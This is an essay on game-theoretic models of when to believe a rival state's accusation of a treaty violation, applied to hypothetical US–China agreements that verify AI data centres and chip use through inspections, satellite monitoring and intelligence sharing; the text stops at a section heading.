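# When to believe a rival's accusation: game-theoretic models of alleged treaty violations, applied to US–China AI agreements

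## What does a game model ask about an accusation between rivals?

Accusations of treaty violations are an ordinary part of arms control, because inspectors cannot look everywhere and states that sign treaties with rivals keep watching them with their own satellites, agents and analysts. Whoever hears an accusation, whether an inspection agency or a government that could impose sanctions, has to decide how much of it to believe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has well-developed models for this situation. Economists built most of them for everyday cases, such as a seller describing goods to a buyer who knows less about them.

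The state best placed to detect a violation is often the one that gains most from alleging it. Because it is a rival, it spends heavily on watching the other side's facilities, and it also benefits when inspectors enter those facilities or other governments sanction their owner. An audience that always believes the rival lets it trigger inspections or sanctions with false accusations, but ignoring it means losing some of the best information available.

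The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban depended partly on this problem. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a request to inspect the site of a tremor could have come from real doubt or from a wish to spy. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

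### The players and what they want

The *accuser* is the state that alleges a violation. It knows what its own intelligence services have seen, which may be a great deal or nothing. If the rival is cheating, the accuser wants the cheating exposed and stopped. But it may also gain when the rival has done nothing wrong, because inspectors may bring back secrets, sanctions may slow a competitor, and a public accusation may give it an excuse to leave a treaty it has come to dislike. An accuser that gains even if the accused is innocent is a *motivated accuser*, and much of the theory is about how far to believe one.

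The *accused* knows whether it has broken the treaty. It wants to avoid discovery if it is guilty and to clear its name if it is innocent, but there are limits to what it will reveal to do so. Daley points out that a single cluster of AI chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks one training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. An innocent government may therefore turn inspectors away, so a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

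The *inspectorate* decides whether to inspect and reports what it finds. Daley imagines a US–China agreement that requires both states to declare large training runs in advance and makes a jointly governed technical secretariat the inspectorate. The secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests access when the evidence suggests a breach. It wants to catch real violations without making unnecessary visits, and it needs both sides to trust it.

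The *governments* that vote on a response or impose sanctions often know little beyond what the other players tell them. They want to punish violators and leave compliant states alone, but they weigh the two possible mistakes differently, and some are allies of the accuser or trading partners of the accused. Even a two-party AI agreement would have such an audience because, as Daley notes, it would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

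Some treaty models leave out most of these players. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments that have agreed to pause frontier AI development but could each resume it in secret. Each pays for monitoring, and a government that detects the other's violation in time restarts its own programme. It can respond by itself, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. Accusations start to matter when the state with the information needs someone else to act on it.

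Gan's game implies that the longer a pause lasts, the less time there is to judge an accusation. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a secret advance begins, the sooner it reaches the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the time the lagging country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. Governments that wait until they are certain about an accusation may therefore be too late to act on it.

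### How far an accusation should move a belief

Before the accusation, the governments give some probability to a violation. This is the *prior*. Afterwards they should hold a new probability, the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

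$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{accused})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{accused})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{accused}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{accused}\mid\text{innocent})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often a guilty state would face this accusation divided by how often an innocent state would. The accusation changes the probability of guilt only through this ratio. A confident tone, a senior spokesman or extensive detail therefore raises that probability only to the extent that it would be rarer if the accused were innocent.

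A fictional treaty with illustrative numbers can serve as a running example. It bans undeclared AI data centres, and one site in the accused state is under suspicion. The prior probability of a violation is 0.10. The accuser's intelligence flags a real violation with probability 0.8 and an innocent site with probability 0.05. Inspectors, if sent, find a real violation with probability 0.7 and never report a false one. The United States and China have no treaty of this kind. Even their November 2026 understanding on human control of military AI was missing from every written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

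There are still good reasons to model the accuser's intelligence as able both to miss real violations and to flag innocent sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A state can also disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates as easier than hiding one under the sea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, so innocent sites attract suspicion too.

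An honest accuser speaks up when its intelligence flags the site and keeps quiet otherwise. It accuses a guilty state with probability 0.8 and an innocent state with probability 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 16. An accusation therefore raises the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a probability of 0.64.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 suspicions like this one, 100 concern real violations and 900 do not. The accuser's intelligence flags 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, producing 125 accusations. The 45 *false alarms*, accusations against a state that has complied, make up more than a third of these even though the accuser never lied. One false alarm is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Only 20 of the 875 cases without an accusation involve real violations, so the accuser's silence lowers the probability of a violation from 0.10 to about 0.02.

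An accuser that alleges a violation whatever it sees will accuse both guilty and innocent states with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the audience's posterior probability of a violation stays at 0.10. This accuser may use the same words as the honest one, and it will be right 100 times in 1,000, but its accusation gives the audience no reason to update because the accuser would have made it either way.

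Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of what the result depends on.

| Case | Prior | Chance of accusation if guilty | Chance of accusation if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest accuser | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Accuser that always alleges a violation | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Honest accuser that never misses a real site | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.69 |
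| Honest accuser with twice as many false flags | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Honest accuser, trusting audience | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.14 |
| Honest accuser, suspicious audience | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.94 |

Perfect detection makes an accusation only slightly more credible, while a few more false flags make it much less credible. An accuser that wants to be believed should therefore care more about how rarely it accuses the innocent than about how many violators it catches. The last two rows matter for politics because two governments can hear the same accusation, agree on how reliable the accuser is, and both reason soundly, yet put the probability of a violation at 0.14 and 0.94 because they started from different views of the accused. For AI, there is little evidence on which to base the prior. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI that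 locates facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

The example also assumes that only one site is under suspicion. An accuser that watches 50 innocent buildings, each with an independent 5% chance of a false flag, will have at least one flag to report about 92% of the time. If it announces one flagged building without mentioning the other 49, the audience needs to judge the accusation by the 92% chance that an innocent *country* would produce a flag, rather than the 5% chance for a single building. The problem gets worse as illegal facilities shrink because, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more candidates to check.

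Governments should act on an accusation when the posterior odds of a violation exceed the harm of acting against an innocent state divided by the harm of letting a guilty one go. If sanctioning an innocent state is three times as bad as leaving a violator unpunished, sanctions require odds above 3, or a probability above 0.75, so the honest accusation's posterior of 0.64 is too low. If inspecting an innocent site does a fifth of the harm of leaving a violating one uninspected, the probability only needs to be above about 0.17 to justify inspection. The prior is below that threshold, but the honest accusation raises the probability well above it. The same accusation can therefore justify inspections without justifying sanctions. The ratio of harms is a political judgement, much like the choice between three inspections and seven.

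### Why honesty has to be an outcome of the model

So far the accuser's honesty has been an assumption. A game model has to derive it from what the accuser wants, or show that it fails. The usual tool is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs that fit together. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course on game theory, gives three conditions for it in games of this kind. Applied to accusations, they are that (1) the accuser says whatever serves it best given how the audience will react, (2) the audience reacts in the way that serves it best given its beliefs, and (3) after any statement the accuser might make in equilibrium, the audience forms its beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the accuser's actual strategy, not the one it professes. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after a statement that no accuser would make in equilibrium, so the modeller has to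 specify those separately.

Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium if the accuser gains from any inspection, whatever the inspectors find. The governments order an inspection once they put the probability of a violation at about 0.17. If they expected honest reporting, they would put it at 0.64 after every accusation and always inspect. An accuser whose intelligence had flagged nothing would then also gain by making an accusation. The governments would foresee this, so they would not expect honest reporting.

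The remaining equilibrium is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the accuser's words do not depend on the truth and the audience ignores them. It meets the conditions because the governments keep their estimate at 0.10 and send nobody, and the accuser has no reason to prefer one message over another when none has any effect. Wolitzky notes that a babbling equilibrium exists in every game where messages don't directly affect payoffs, even between players who want the same thing. Its existence alone therefore doesn't show that an accusation is worthless. We also need to know whether a more informative equilibrium exists. One does when the two sides have identical interests. When their interests are directly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses, no equilibrium leaves either side better off than babbling would.

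In a *separating equilibrium*, accusers with real grounds behave differently from those without, so an accusation reveals which kind the accuser is. This requires something that makes accusing unattractive to a state that has seen nothing, perhaps the embarrassment of an *empty inspection* (one that finds no violation), provided that the embarrassment outweighs whatever the accuser gains from the visit. Even then, the accusation reveals only what the accuser has seen, and the accuser can be mistaken. In the running example, a perfectly separating accusation still leaves the audience's probability of a violation at 0.64, because that is the probability of a violation given a flag.

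### Assertions, evidence and tips

The equilibrium also depends on what statements or evidence the accuser can offer. *Cheap talk* is a claim that requires no sacrifice to make, binds no one and cannot be checked directly, such as a minister's statement that the rival has a hidden data centre. A state can make that statement with or without grounds, so in Wolitzky's terms the set of available messages is the same whatever the truth is.

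*Hard evidence* is material that the accuser can withhold but cannot easily fake, such as an authenticated image or record. A state can't produce a genuine photograph of a building that doesn't exist, but it can choose which photographs to release.

A *tip* tells inspectors where to look, so that their finding rests on evidence they collect themselves. An accusation that would be cheap talk in a speech can be a tip in a letter to inspectors, provided it names a place they can visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, relied partly on tips from states when it found that North Korea had submitted false reports and was probably hiding secret facilities.

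Several plans for AI agreements combine ways of spotting possible violations with inspections to check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite images and open sources alongside inspections of suspect sites, but says that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals. Six include *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits that one treaty party can trigger by accusing another, and five protect whistleblowers.

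## When does an accusation without evidence tell anyone anything?

A government can allege a violation long before it releases evidence, and sometimes it never releases any. The audience then has only the accusation and what it knows about the accuser's possible motives. How informative the accusation is depends mostly on how far the accuser's interests differ from the audience's.

### When interests differ a little

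*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model on which most later work on cheap talk is based. A sender learns a fact and sends a message that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. A receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. For treaties, the fact could be how serious a violation is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The governments judging the accusation want their response to match the seriousness of the violation. The accuser wants a response that is tougher by a fixed amount, called its bias.

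Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the governments believed exact reports, an accuser that had seen a violation of 0.3 would report 0.4 and get the response it wanted. The governments would expect this padding, so they wouldn't believe exact reports. They can believe a rougher report, in which the accuser says "minor" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. They then respond with the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An accuser that has seen a violation of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, so it prefers the 0.15 it gets for "minor" to the 0.65 it gets for "serious". An accuser that has seen exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so the boundary falls there.

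The number of usable categories falls as the bias grows. Wolitzky's equation for the boundaries implies that $N$ categories are possible only if $2N(N-1)b<1$, where $b$ is the bias. A bias of 0.02 allows five categories and a bias of 0.05 allows three. At 0.25 or above, only one is possible, so the accuser is babbling.

The accuser also loses when its messages are imprecise. Crawford and Sobel show that, before it learns what has happened, the sender also prefers the equilibrium with the most categories. A government with a slight reputation for exaggerating therefore can't convey a precise warning even when it has one.

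This model fits an ally that is a little more hawkish than its audience. It fits a rival less well, because the accuser in the model still wants a mild response to a mild violation, while a rival may want the toughest response available no matter what it has seen.

### When the accuser always wants an inspection

Honest reporting breaks down when the accuser wants an inspection whether or not its rival is guilty, as in the running example. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, shows that no other way of choosing between two messages, here "guilty" and "nothing to report", lets such an accuser persuade anyone. Applied to accusations, the argument has three steps.

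1. Averaged over everything the accuser might say, the audience's posterior must equal its prior. If the audience expected to be more suspicious after listening, it should be more suspicious already. So if "guilty" raises the probability of a violation, "nothing to report" must lower it.
2. The accuser wants the audience to be as suspicious as possible. It therefore says "guilty" whatever it has seen.
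3. A word that the accuser uses whatever it has seen leaves the posterior at the prior, which contradicts the assumption that it raised suspicion.

Lying only some of the time doesn't help. An accuser that wants an inspection would sometimes admit to having seen nothing only if the admission led to the same chance of an inspection as an accusation, and then its words would have no influence on what happens.

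*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for adversaries that try to reassure each other. Hostile and peaceful governments both want the other side to cooperate, so they choose their words in the same way. But the paper also finds that messages convey some information if there is even an arbitrarily small difference in how much sending a message hurts each type. Babbling requires every type of accuser to want the same response and to be hurt equally by making the accusation. This is a demanding assumption, and it can fail in several ways.

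### When the audience is unsure of the accuser's motive

The simplest is that some accusers are sincere. Let $q$ be the chance that the accuser alleges a violation regardless of what it sees. With probability $1-q$ it reports honestly, with the running example's flag rates of 0.8 and 0.05. Then

$$P(\text{accused}\mid\text{guilty})=q+0.8(1-q),\qquad P(\text{accused}\mid\text{innocent})=q+0.05(1-q).$$

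At $q=0.2$, a suspected violator is accused with probability 0.84 and a suspected innocent state with probability 0.24. If 100 of 1,000 suspicions are justified, the governments hear 84 accusations against violators and 216 against innocent states. The posterior probability that an accused state is a violator is then 84 out of 300, or 0.28.

| Chance of accusing regardless ($q$) | Accused if guilty | Accused if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after an accusation | Posterior after silence |
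|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.145 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 | never silent |

An accusation loses credibility quickly at first as the chance of bad faith rises. A one-in-ten chance of bad faith lowers the posterior probability of guilt from 0.64 to 0.39, because a bad-faith accuser accuses innocent states as readily as guilty ones and nine out of ten suspects are innocent.

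The accusation can still be worth acting on. With the threshold of about 0.17 from the running example, the governments should send inspectors as long as $q$ is below about 0.47, although at $q=0.2$, 72% of the inspections go to innocent sites. Above 0.47 they should ignore the accuser. They then also ignore a sincere accuser with a real flag, because a motivated accuser could say the same things.

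Choosing $q$ is hard because the governments can't observe it. A rival's past honesty on small matters is weak evidence of what it will do when a false accusation would gain it a great deal. So $q$ depends on the particular accusation as much as on the accuser, and it should be higher when an inspection or a sanction would be especially useful to the accuser.

### When a false accusation would put something the accuser values at risk

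In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The answer was only words, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that Russia had good reason to believe the answer. Russia could have responded by allying with France, Germany's main enemy, so Germany would have risked such an answer only if Austria mattered a great deal to it.

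In Trager's model, one state decides whether to threaten another. The target can respond to a threat by backing down, but it can also arm, find allies, mobilise or strike first. A government that cares little about the issue keeps quiet to avoid provoking the target, so a threat is evidence that the government making it cares about the issue. In one numerical example, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. A threat raises this to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it to zero. If preparing for war wouldn't improve the target's position, threats have no influence.

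Trager counts these messages as costless, even though the receiver's reaction may hurt the sender. A message that a state must pay $100 to send is a costly signal, but a free message that leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender is still cheap talk, because the harm comes from the receiver's response.

An accusation differs from a threat because it is about somebody else's actions rather than the sender's own intentions. The mechanism for threats carries over to accusations only if the response hurts an accuser without grounds more than one with grounds. The accuser's interest in the treaty's survival can have this effect, because the treaty is worth more to the accuser if the rival is keeping it.

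Suppose the treaty is worth 100 points to the accuser if the rival complies and nothing if the rival is cheating, and that an accusation has a one-in-five chance of ending it. An accuser whose intelligence has flagged the site puts the probability of cheating at 0.64. The treaty is then worth 36 points, and the accuser expects to lose about 7 of them by accusing. Without a flag, the treaty is worth about 98 points and the expected loss is about 20. If the accuser gains 10 points from an inspection whatever the inspectors find, it will accuse only when it has a flag. If it gains 25, it will accuse with or without one.

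The obvious objection is that an accuser may want the treaty to fail. A government looking for an excuse to leave gains from the collapse, so nothing restrains it and its accusation says more about its own plans than about the rival's conduct. The risk can also be too large. If an accusation had an even chance of ending the treaty, the accuser with a flag would expect to lose 18 points in order to gain 10, so it would keep quiet about a violation that was probably real. (Trager finds the same thing with threats: when the danger is too great, even determined states don't make them.)

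Trager also mentions an older argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis, that a state with a stake in the current international system may avoid lying so that governments can keep believing one another. This seems a weak restraint on a single accusation, since one lie does little damage to the system and may bring the liar a large gain.

*Reciprocal inspections* can also restrain an accuser if it expects that accusing its rival will bring inspectors to its own sites. Suppose the accuser gains 100 points from exposing a real violation and 10 from any visit to the rival, but loses 30 from a return visit. With a flag, it expects to gain 10 + 100 × 0.64 × 0.7, or about 55 points, which exceeds the 30-point loss, so it accuses. Without a flag, it expects to gain only about 12, so it stays silent.

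This works only if the accuser cares about exposing real violations. If it only wants to look inside the rival's facilities, the return visit does it the same harm whether or not it has grounds for the accusation, so others learn nothing about the accused. The harm also varies between countries, so a government with little to hide can make accusations freely, while one that regards its own computing clusters as highly secret may not dare to make even a justified one.

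### When the accuser speaks against its own interest

An accuser that always wants a tougher response has no reason to understate what it knows. Wolitzky describes the corresponding idea in the Crawford–Sobel model, where a sender biased towards higher actions should be able to credibly "confess" that the truth is at the very bottom of the scale. So if a hostile government says a suspect site is harmless, other governments should give that a good deal of weight. They should also take an accusation more seriously if it embarrasses the accuser, such as one revealing that its own companies supplied the chips for an illegal data centre.

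Rivals don't often make concessions, and some apparent ones are tactical. A government preparing a response might publicly clear its rival so that the rival relaxes. It might also admit to something small so that others will believe a larger claim later.

Partial concessions are more common, and *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) explains how they can convey information. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they were not now talking about Laos. Kennedy wanted to convince him that the United States would not give way over Berlin, and it helped to admit that Laos mattered less.

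In Trager's worked example there are two issues, and the sender has a 60% chance of being willing to fight over each. Before any message, the other side puts the probability that the sender would fight over both at 36%. A sender that cares about only one issue says so, because this is sure to win it that issue. If it claimed that both mattered, it would have a 64% chance of winning both and a 36% chance of winning neither, which is worse on average (39.2 points against 45). Only senders that care about both issues or about neither claim that both matter, so this claim raises the other side's estimate from 36% to 69%.

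The equivalent for a treaty would be an accuser that alleges an undeclared data centre but volunteers that the rival's declared sites are in order. This is more believable than an allegation that the rival is breaking every clause, as long as the accuser loses something by conceding this. But Trager proves that some senders lie in every equilibrium of the model, and if the audience treats every concession as a sign of weakness, nobody will offer one.

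### When everyone knows what the accuser wants

If an accuser wants an inspection whether or not its rival cheated, its unsupported accusation tells others nothing about whether the rival did. The accuser can still convey information when there are several suspects, by comparing them. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) gives the example of a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are and gains viewers by exaggerating either one. Viewers have no reason to believe the network if it says that both are terrible, but it can credibly say which is worse, because making one scandal look worse then makes the other look milder. If viewers know that the network favours one story, they change their estimate less when it plays up that story than when it plays up the other.

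Suppose the running example has two suspect sites, each with a prior of 0.10, and an accuser that can name only one of them. The accuser wants an inspection but doesn't care where. It gains nothing by naming the wrong site, so it may as well name one that its intelligence has flagged, and it picks at random if the flags don't favour either. The named site's probability of a violation rises to about 0.17, roughly the threshold for inspection, and the other's falls to about 0.03. With five sites, the named one reaches 0.32. Inspectors learn where to start, but nothing about how many violations there are in total.

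Real rivals care where inspectors go, because some buildings contain better secrets than others. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies a think tank that prefers one reform to another and advises a lawmaker who wants to pass whichever is good. To apply the same numbers to inspections, suppose that exactly one of two sites is illegal, that each is equally likely to be illegal, and that inspectors will visit a site only if they are at least 75% sure it is the illegal one. The accuser values a visit to site 2 twice as much as a visit to site 1.

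If inspectors always followed the accuser's advice, it would always name site 2. In one equilibrium, it names site 2 whenever that site is guilty and a third of the time when it isn't. An accusation against site 1 is then always true, and inspectors act on it. An accusation against site 2 is true 75% of the time, which leaves inspectors indifferent between acting on it and not, and they act on it half the time. The accuser values a half chance of a visit to site 2 as much as a certain visit to site 1, so it has no reason to lie more often. Lipnowski and Ravid's general point is that a sender of this kind becomes believable by making its most self-serving message less informative.

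The weakness of all these equilibria is that the accuser is indifferent between its messages. Wolitzky points out that even a slight private preference left out of the model would probably determine what the accuser said, rather than the truth. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria survives slight uncertainty about what the sender wants. This is a serious problem for applying them to rival states, since no outsider knows exactly how much a government wants to see inside a particular building. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), even a tiny amount of private information held by the audience also undermines some of these equilibria, and inspectors with their own satellite images will usually have some.

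Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that an audience nearly sure of the sender's preferences can still, under mild conditions, learn from a sender who has the preferences it expects. Steg and colleagues show that when the sender cares slightly about the truth and the audience knows this, the sender can still achieve its best payoff for some such preferences. I don't expect governments to follow the exact mixtures in these models. But a comparison between sites gives a motivated accuser less reason to lie than a flat allegation does, so it deserves more weight.

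Some accusers will refuse to say which sites are more suspicious than others. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a sender does worse by making such comparisons if it prefers moderate suspicion everywhere to strong suspicion in one place. A government that wants sanctions on its rival's whole AI industry may have this preference. If so, it will do better by alleging widespread cheating without naming a site. But a government might also be vague to protect its intelligence sources, so vagueness isn't proof of bad faith.

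### What a rival's silence implies

If the accuser is babbling, neither its accusations nor its silence tells the audience anything. But if the audience is only unsure of the accuser's motive, silence can tell it more than an accusation. At $q=0.5$, an accusation raises the probability of a violation from 0.10 to 0.16, while silence lowers it to 0.02. The probability after silence, shown in the last column of the table, is 0.02 for every value of $q$ below 1 because a bad-faith accuser always accuses, so silence can come only from a sincere accuser whose intelligence has flagged nothing.

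That calculation assumes a sincere accuser always reports what it sees, but states have reasons not to. Trager's example is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. If Israel had threatened the reactor beforehand, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences, so Israel was better off hiding its intentions. A state that has spotted a violation may also prefer to prepare its response in secret, and one that is cheating too may fear a return inspection. If a sincere accuser doesn't report half of its flags, the probability after silence is about 0.06 instead of 0.02.

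Silence is also weaker evidence of compliance when the rival would probably miss a violation. If its intelligence caught only 30% of violations, perhaps because the data centres were too small for satellites to pick out, its silence would lower the probability of a violation only from 0.10 to about 0.08.

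## What should be inferred when the accuser shows only part of its evidence?

Governments that accuse a rival often release some evidence, such as a satellite photograph or a transcript of a phone call, and the audience has to decide what to infer about anything they withhold. Economists have worked out the conditions under which the audience can assume that withheld evidence is weak because an accuser with good evidence would show it. Relations between rival states meet few of these conditions.

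### When everything comes out

Suppose everyone knows that the accuser has a photograph of the suspect site, that photographs can't be faked, and that the accuser wants the audience to be as suspicious as possible. As in the running example, 100 of 1,000 suspicions concern real violations. The photographs fall into four groups.

| Photograph | Cases | Real violations | Probability of a violation once shown |
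|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Weak | 250 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Blank | 600 | 5 | 0.01 |

If accusers never showed their photographs, the audience would keep its prior of 0.10 that a violation occurred. Accusers with strong or moderate photographs would do better by showing them. Once they do, only accusers with weak or blank photographs refuse, and the probability of a violation after a refusal drops to 20 in 850, or about 0.02. An accuser with a weak photograph then gains by showing it too, because the audience would put the probability at 0.06 instead of 0.02. Only accusers with blank photographs still refuse, so the audience can infer from a refusal that the photograph is blank.

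Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed that sellers would reveal the quality of their goods because buyers would assume the worst about anything left unsaid. Under this *unravelling* result, the audience needs no power to compel disclosure.

### Why a government can refuse without admitting anything

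The result fails if the accuser may have no photograph at all and can't prove that it has none. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed this for company managers when investors don't know whether the managers have any news. Suppose our accuser has a photograph only half the time. Out of 1,000 accusers, 500 have no photograph, and 50 of them are right to suspect a violation. Another 425 have a weak or blank photograph that they refuse to show, and 10 of them are right. The probability of a violation after a refusal is therefore 60 in 925, or 0.065. This is slightly higher than the probability after a weak photograph is shown, so accusers with weak photographs withhold them. Governments that took a refusal as proof of a blank photograph would put the probability at 0.01, which is far too low.

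If the audience is at least 57% sure that the accuser has a photograph, the accuser releases even a weak one. An audience can therefore learn more by asking for something the accuser must have, such as a commercial satellite's images from particular dates, than by asking for "the evidence". This approach is harder with spy satellites and agents because their coverage is secret.

Releasing evidence can also weaken the accuser's ability to gather intelligence. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson use the term "disclosure dilemma" for cases where a government would like to prove its rival's guilt, but the proof would help others evade its intelligence services in future. They give the example of drone photographs that Germany released during the Yugoslav wars, which alerted Serbian leaders and let them return to mass graves to scatter the evidence. After the Cuban missile crisis,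 a 1963 CIA memo complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

In the earlier case, everyone knows that the accuser has a photograph. If exposing its source hurts the accuser as much as a drop of 40 percentage points in the audience's probability of a violation, the accuser still shows a strong photograph but withholds a moderate one. The moderate photograph would have raised the probability to 0.40, well above the 0.17 that justifies an inspection in the running example. Because the accuser withholds it, the audience puts the probability at 0.06 and doesn't inspect.

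Protecting intelligence sources and methods doesn't always justify withholding evidence. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little harm when the target can't adapt or already knows about the collection method. A government that refuses to release ordinary satellite images of a site its rival knows it is watching should get less benefit of the doubt than one protecting an agent.

An accuser can remove the sensitive parts of its evidence before sharing it. American agencies already write "tearlines", which the National Intelligence University (2024) defines as portions of an intelligence report approved for disclosure. But the details that expose a source are often the ones that would let a sceptic check the claim, and without them the audience mostly has to judge the accusation by the accuser's motives. Showing the full file only to governments the accuser trusts doesn't solve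 this either, because it may need to persuade others. In Carnegie and Carson's example, an American government might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

### Releasing only the incriminating items

An accuser can also mislead with genuine evidence. Suppose it looks for signs of an illegal data centre, such as unusual power use or large cooling units. Each sign appears at an illegal site with probability 0.6 and at an innocent one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The accuser announces that it has found three.

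Each sign the accuser found triples the odds of a violation. If it looked for only the three signs it showed, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 0.75. But if it looked for ten and left out the seven it didn't find, each missing sign should halve the odds. The probability is then about 0.02, so the full evidence would have made a violation much less likely than the initial 0.1.

An audience that thinks the accuser is equally likely to have looked for three signs or ten should put the probability of a violation at 0.12, barely above its starting estimate. This also hurts an honest accuser that looked for three signs and found all three, because it can't prove that it looked for no others. The most useful question for the audience is what the accuser looked for and did not find. The accused has a reason to supply the missing evidence itself, although it may refuse because that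 would reveal too much about a legal but secret facility.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows that, under certain conditions, the best policy an audience could commit to in advance for treating incomplete evidence gives the same result as responding sensibly to whatever it sees. In the model, one side holds evidence, can reveal any part of it and always wants the strongest response. The other side, the audience, wants its response to fit the facts. The model also assumes that the first side slightly prefers to tell the whole truth when it gains nothing by hiding any of it.

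In the photograph example, the accuser would reveal a blank photograph only if governments promised to respond to it at least as strongly as to a refusal, so revealing it would not help the accused. This argument covers only promises about how to treat evidence that the accuser presents. Governments can still gain by collecting their own evidence or by punishing omissions that come to light later.

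### Giving the evidence to inspectors in confidence

Carnegie and Carson propose resolving the disclosure dilemma through an international organisation that can keep secrets. A government gives it sensitive material, its experts check this against other sources, and it publishes only its conclusions. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential information, the United States supplied intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević.

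Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, test the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), using new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They conclude that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The causal claim warrants caution. Their wider project compares organisations before and after improvements in confidentiality, and they acknowledge that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. The agency also gained broader inspection powers in the 1990s, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme. Either change could have produced more sharing and fewer suspect sites without better protection of secrets. A fall in suspected facilities could also mean that states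 were hiding them better. And nobody outside a government can count the intelligence it decided not to share, so more disclosures need not mean that the agency saw a larger proportion of what states knew.

Confidentiality doesn't prevent selection either. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to share evidence that incriminates their rivals and withhold evidence that incriminates themselves or their friends, which they acknowledge gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. An inspectorate can therefore receive only genuine documents and still have a selective file, like the one with three signs out of ten. Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) describes sharing intelligence as risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

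Leaks are another problem. An official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He still thought the arrangement worthwhile because it kept everyone else out. But that helps little if the accused is one of those few governments, as it would be in a US–China agreement.

### Why an enforcer may hide a violation

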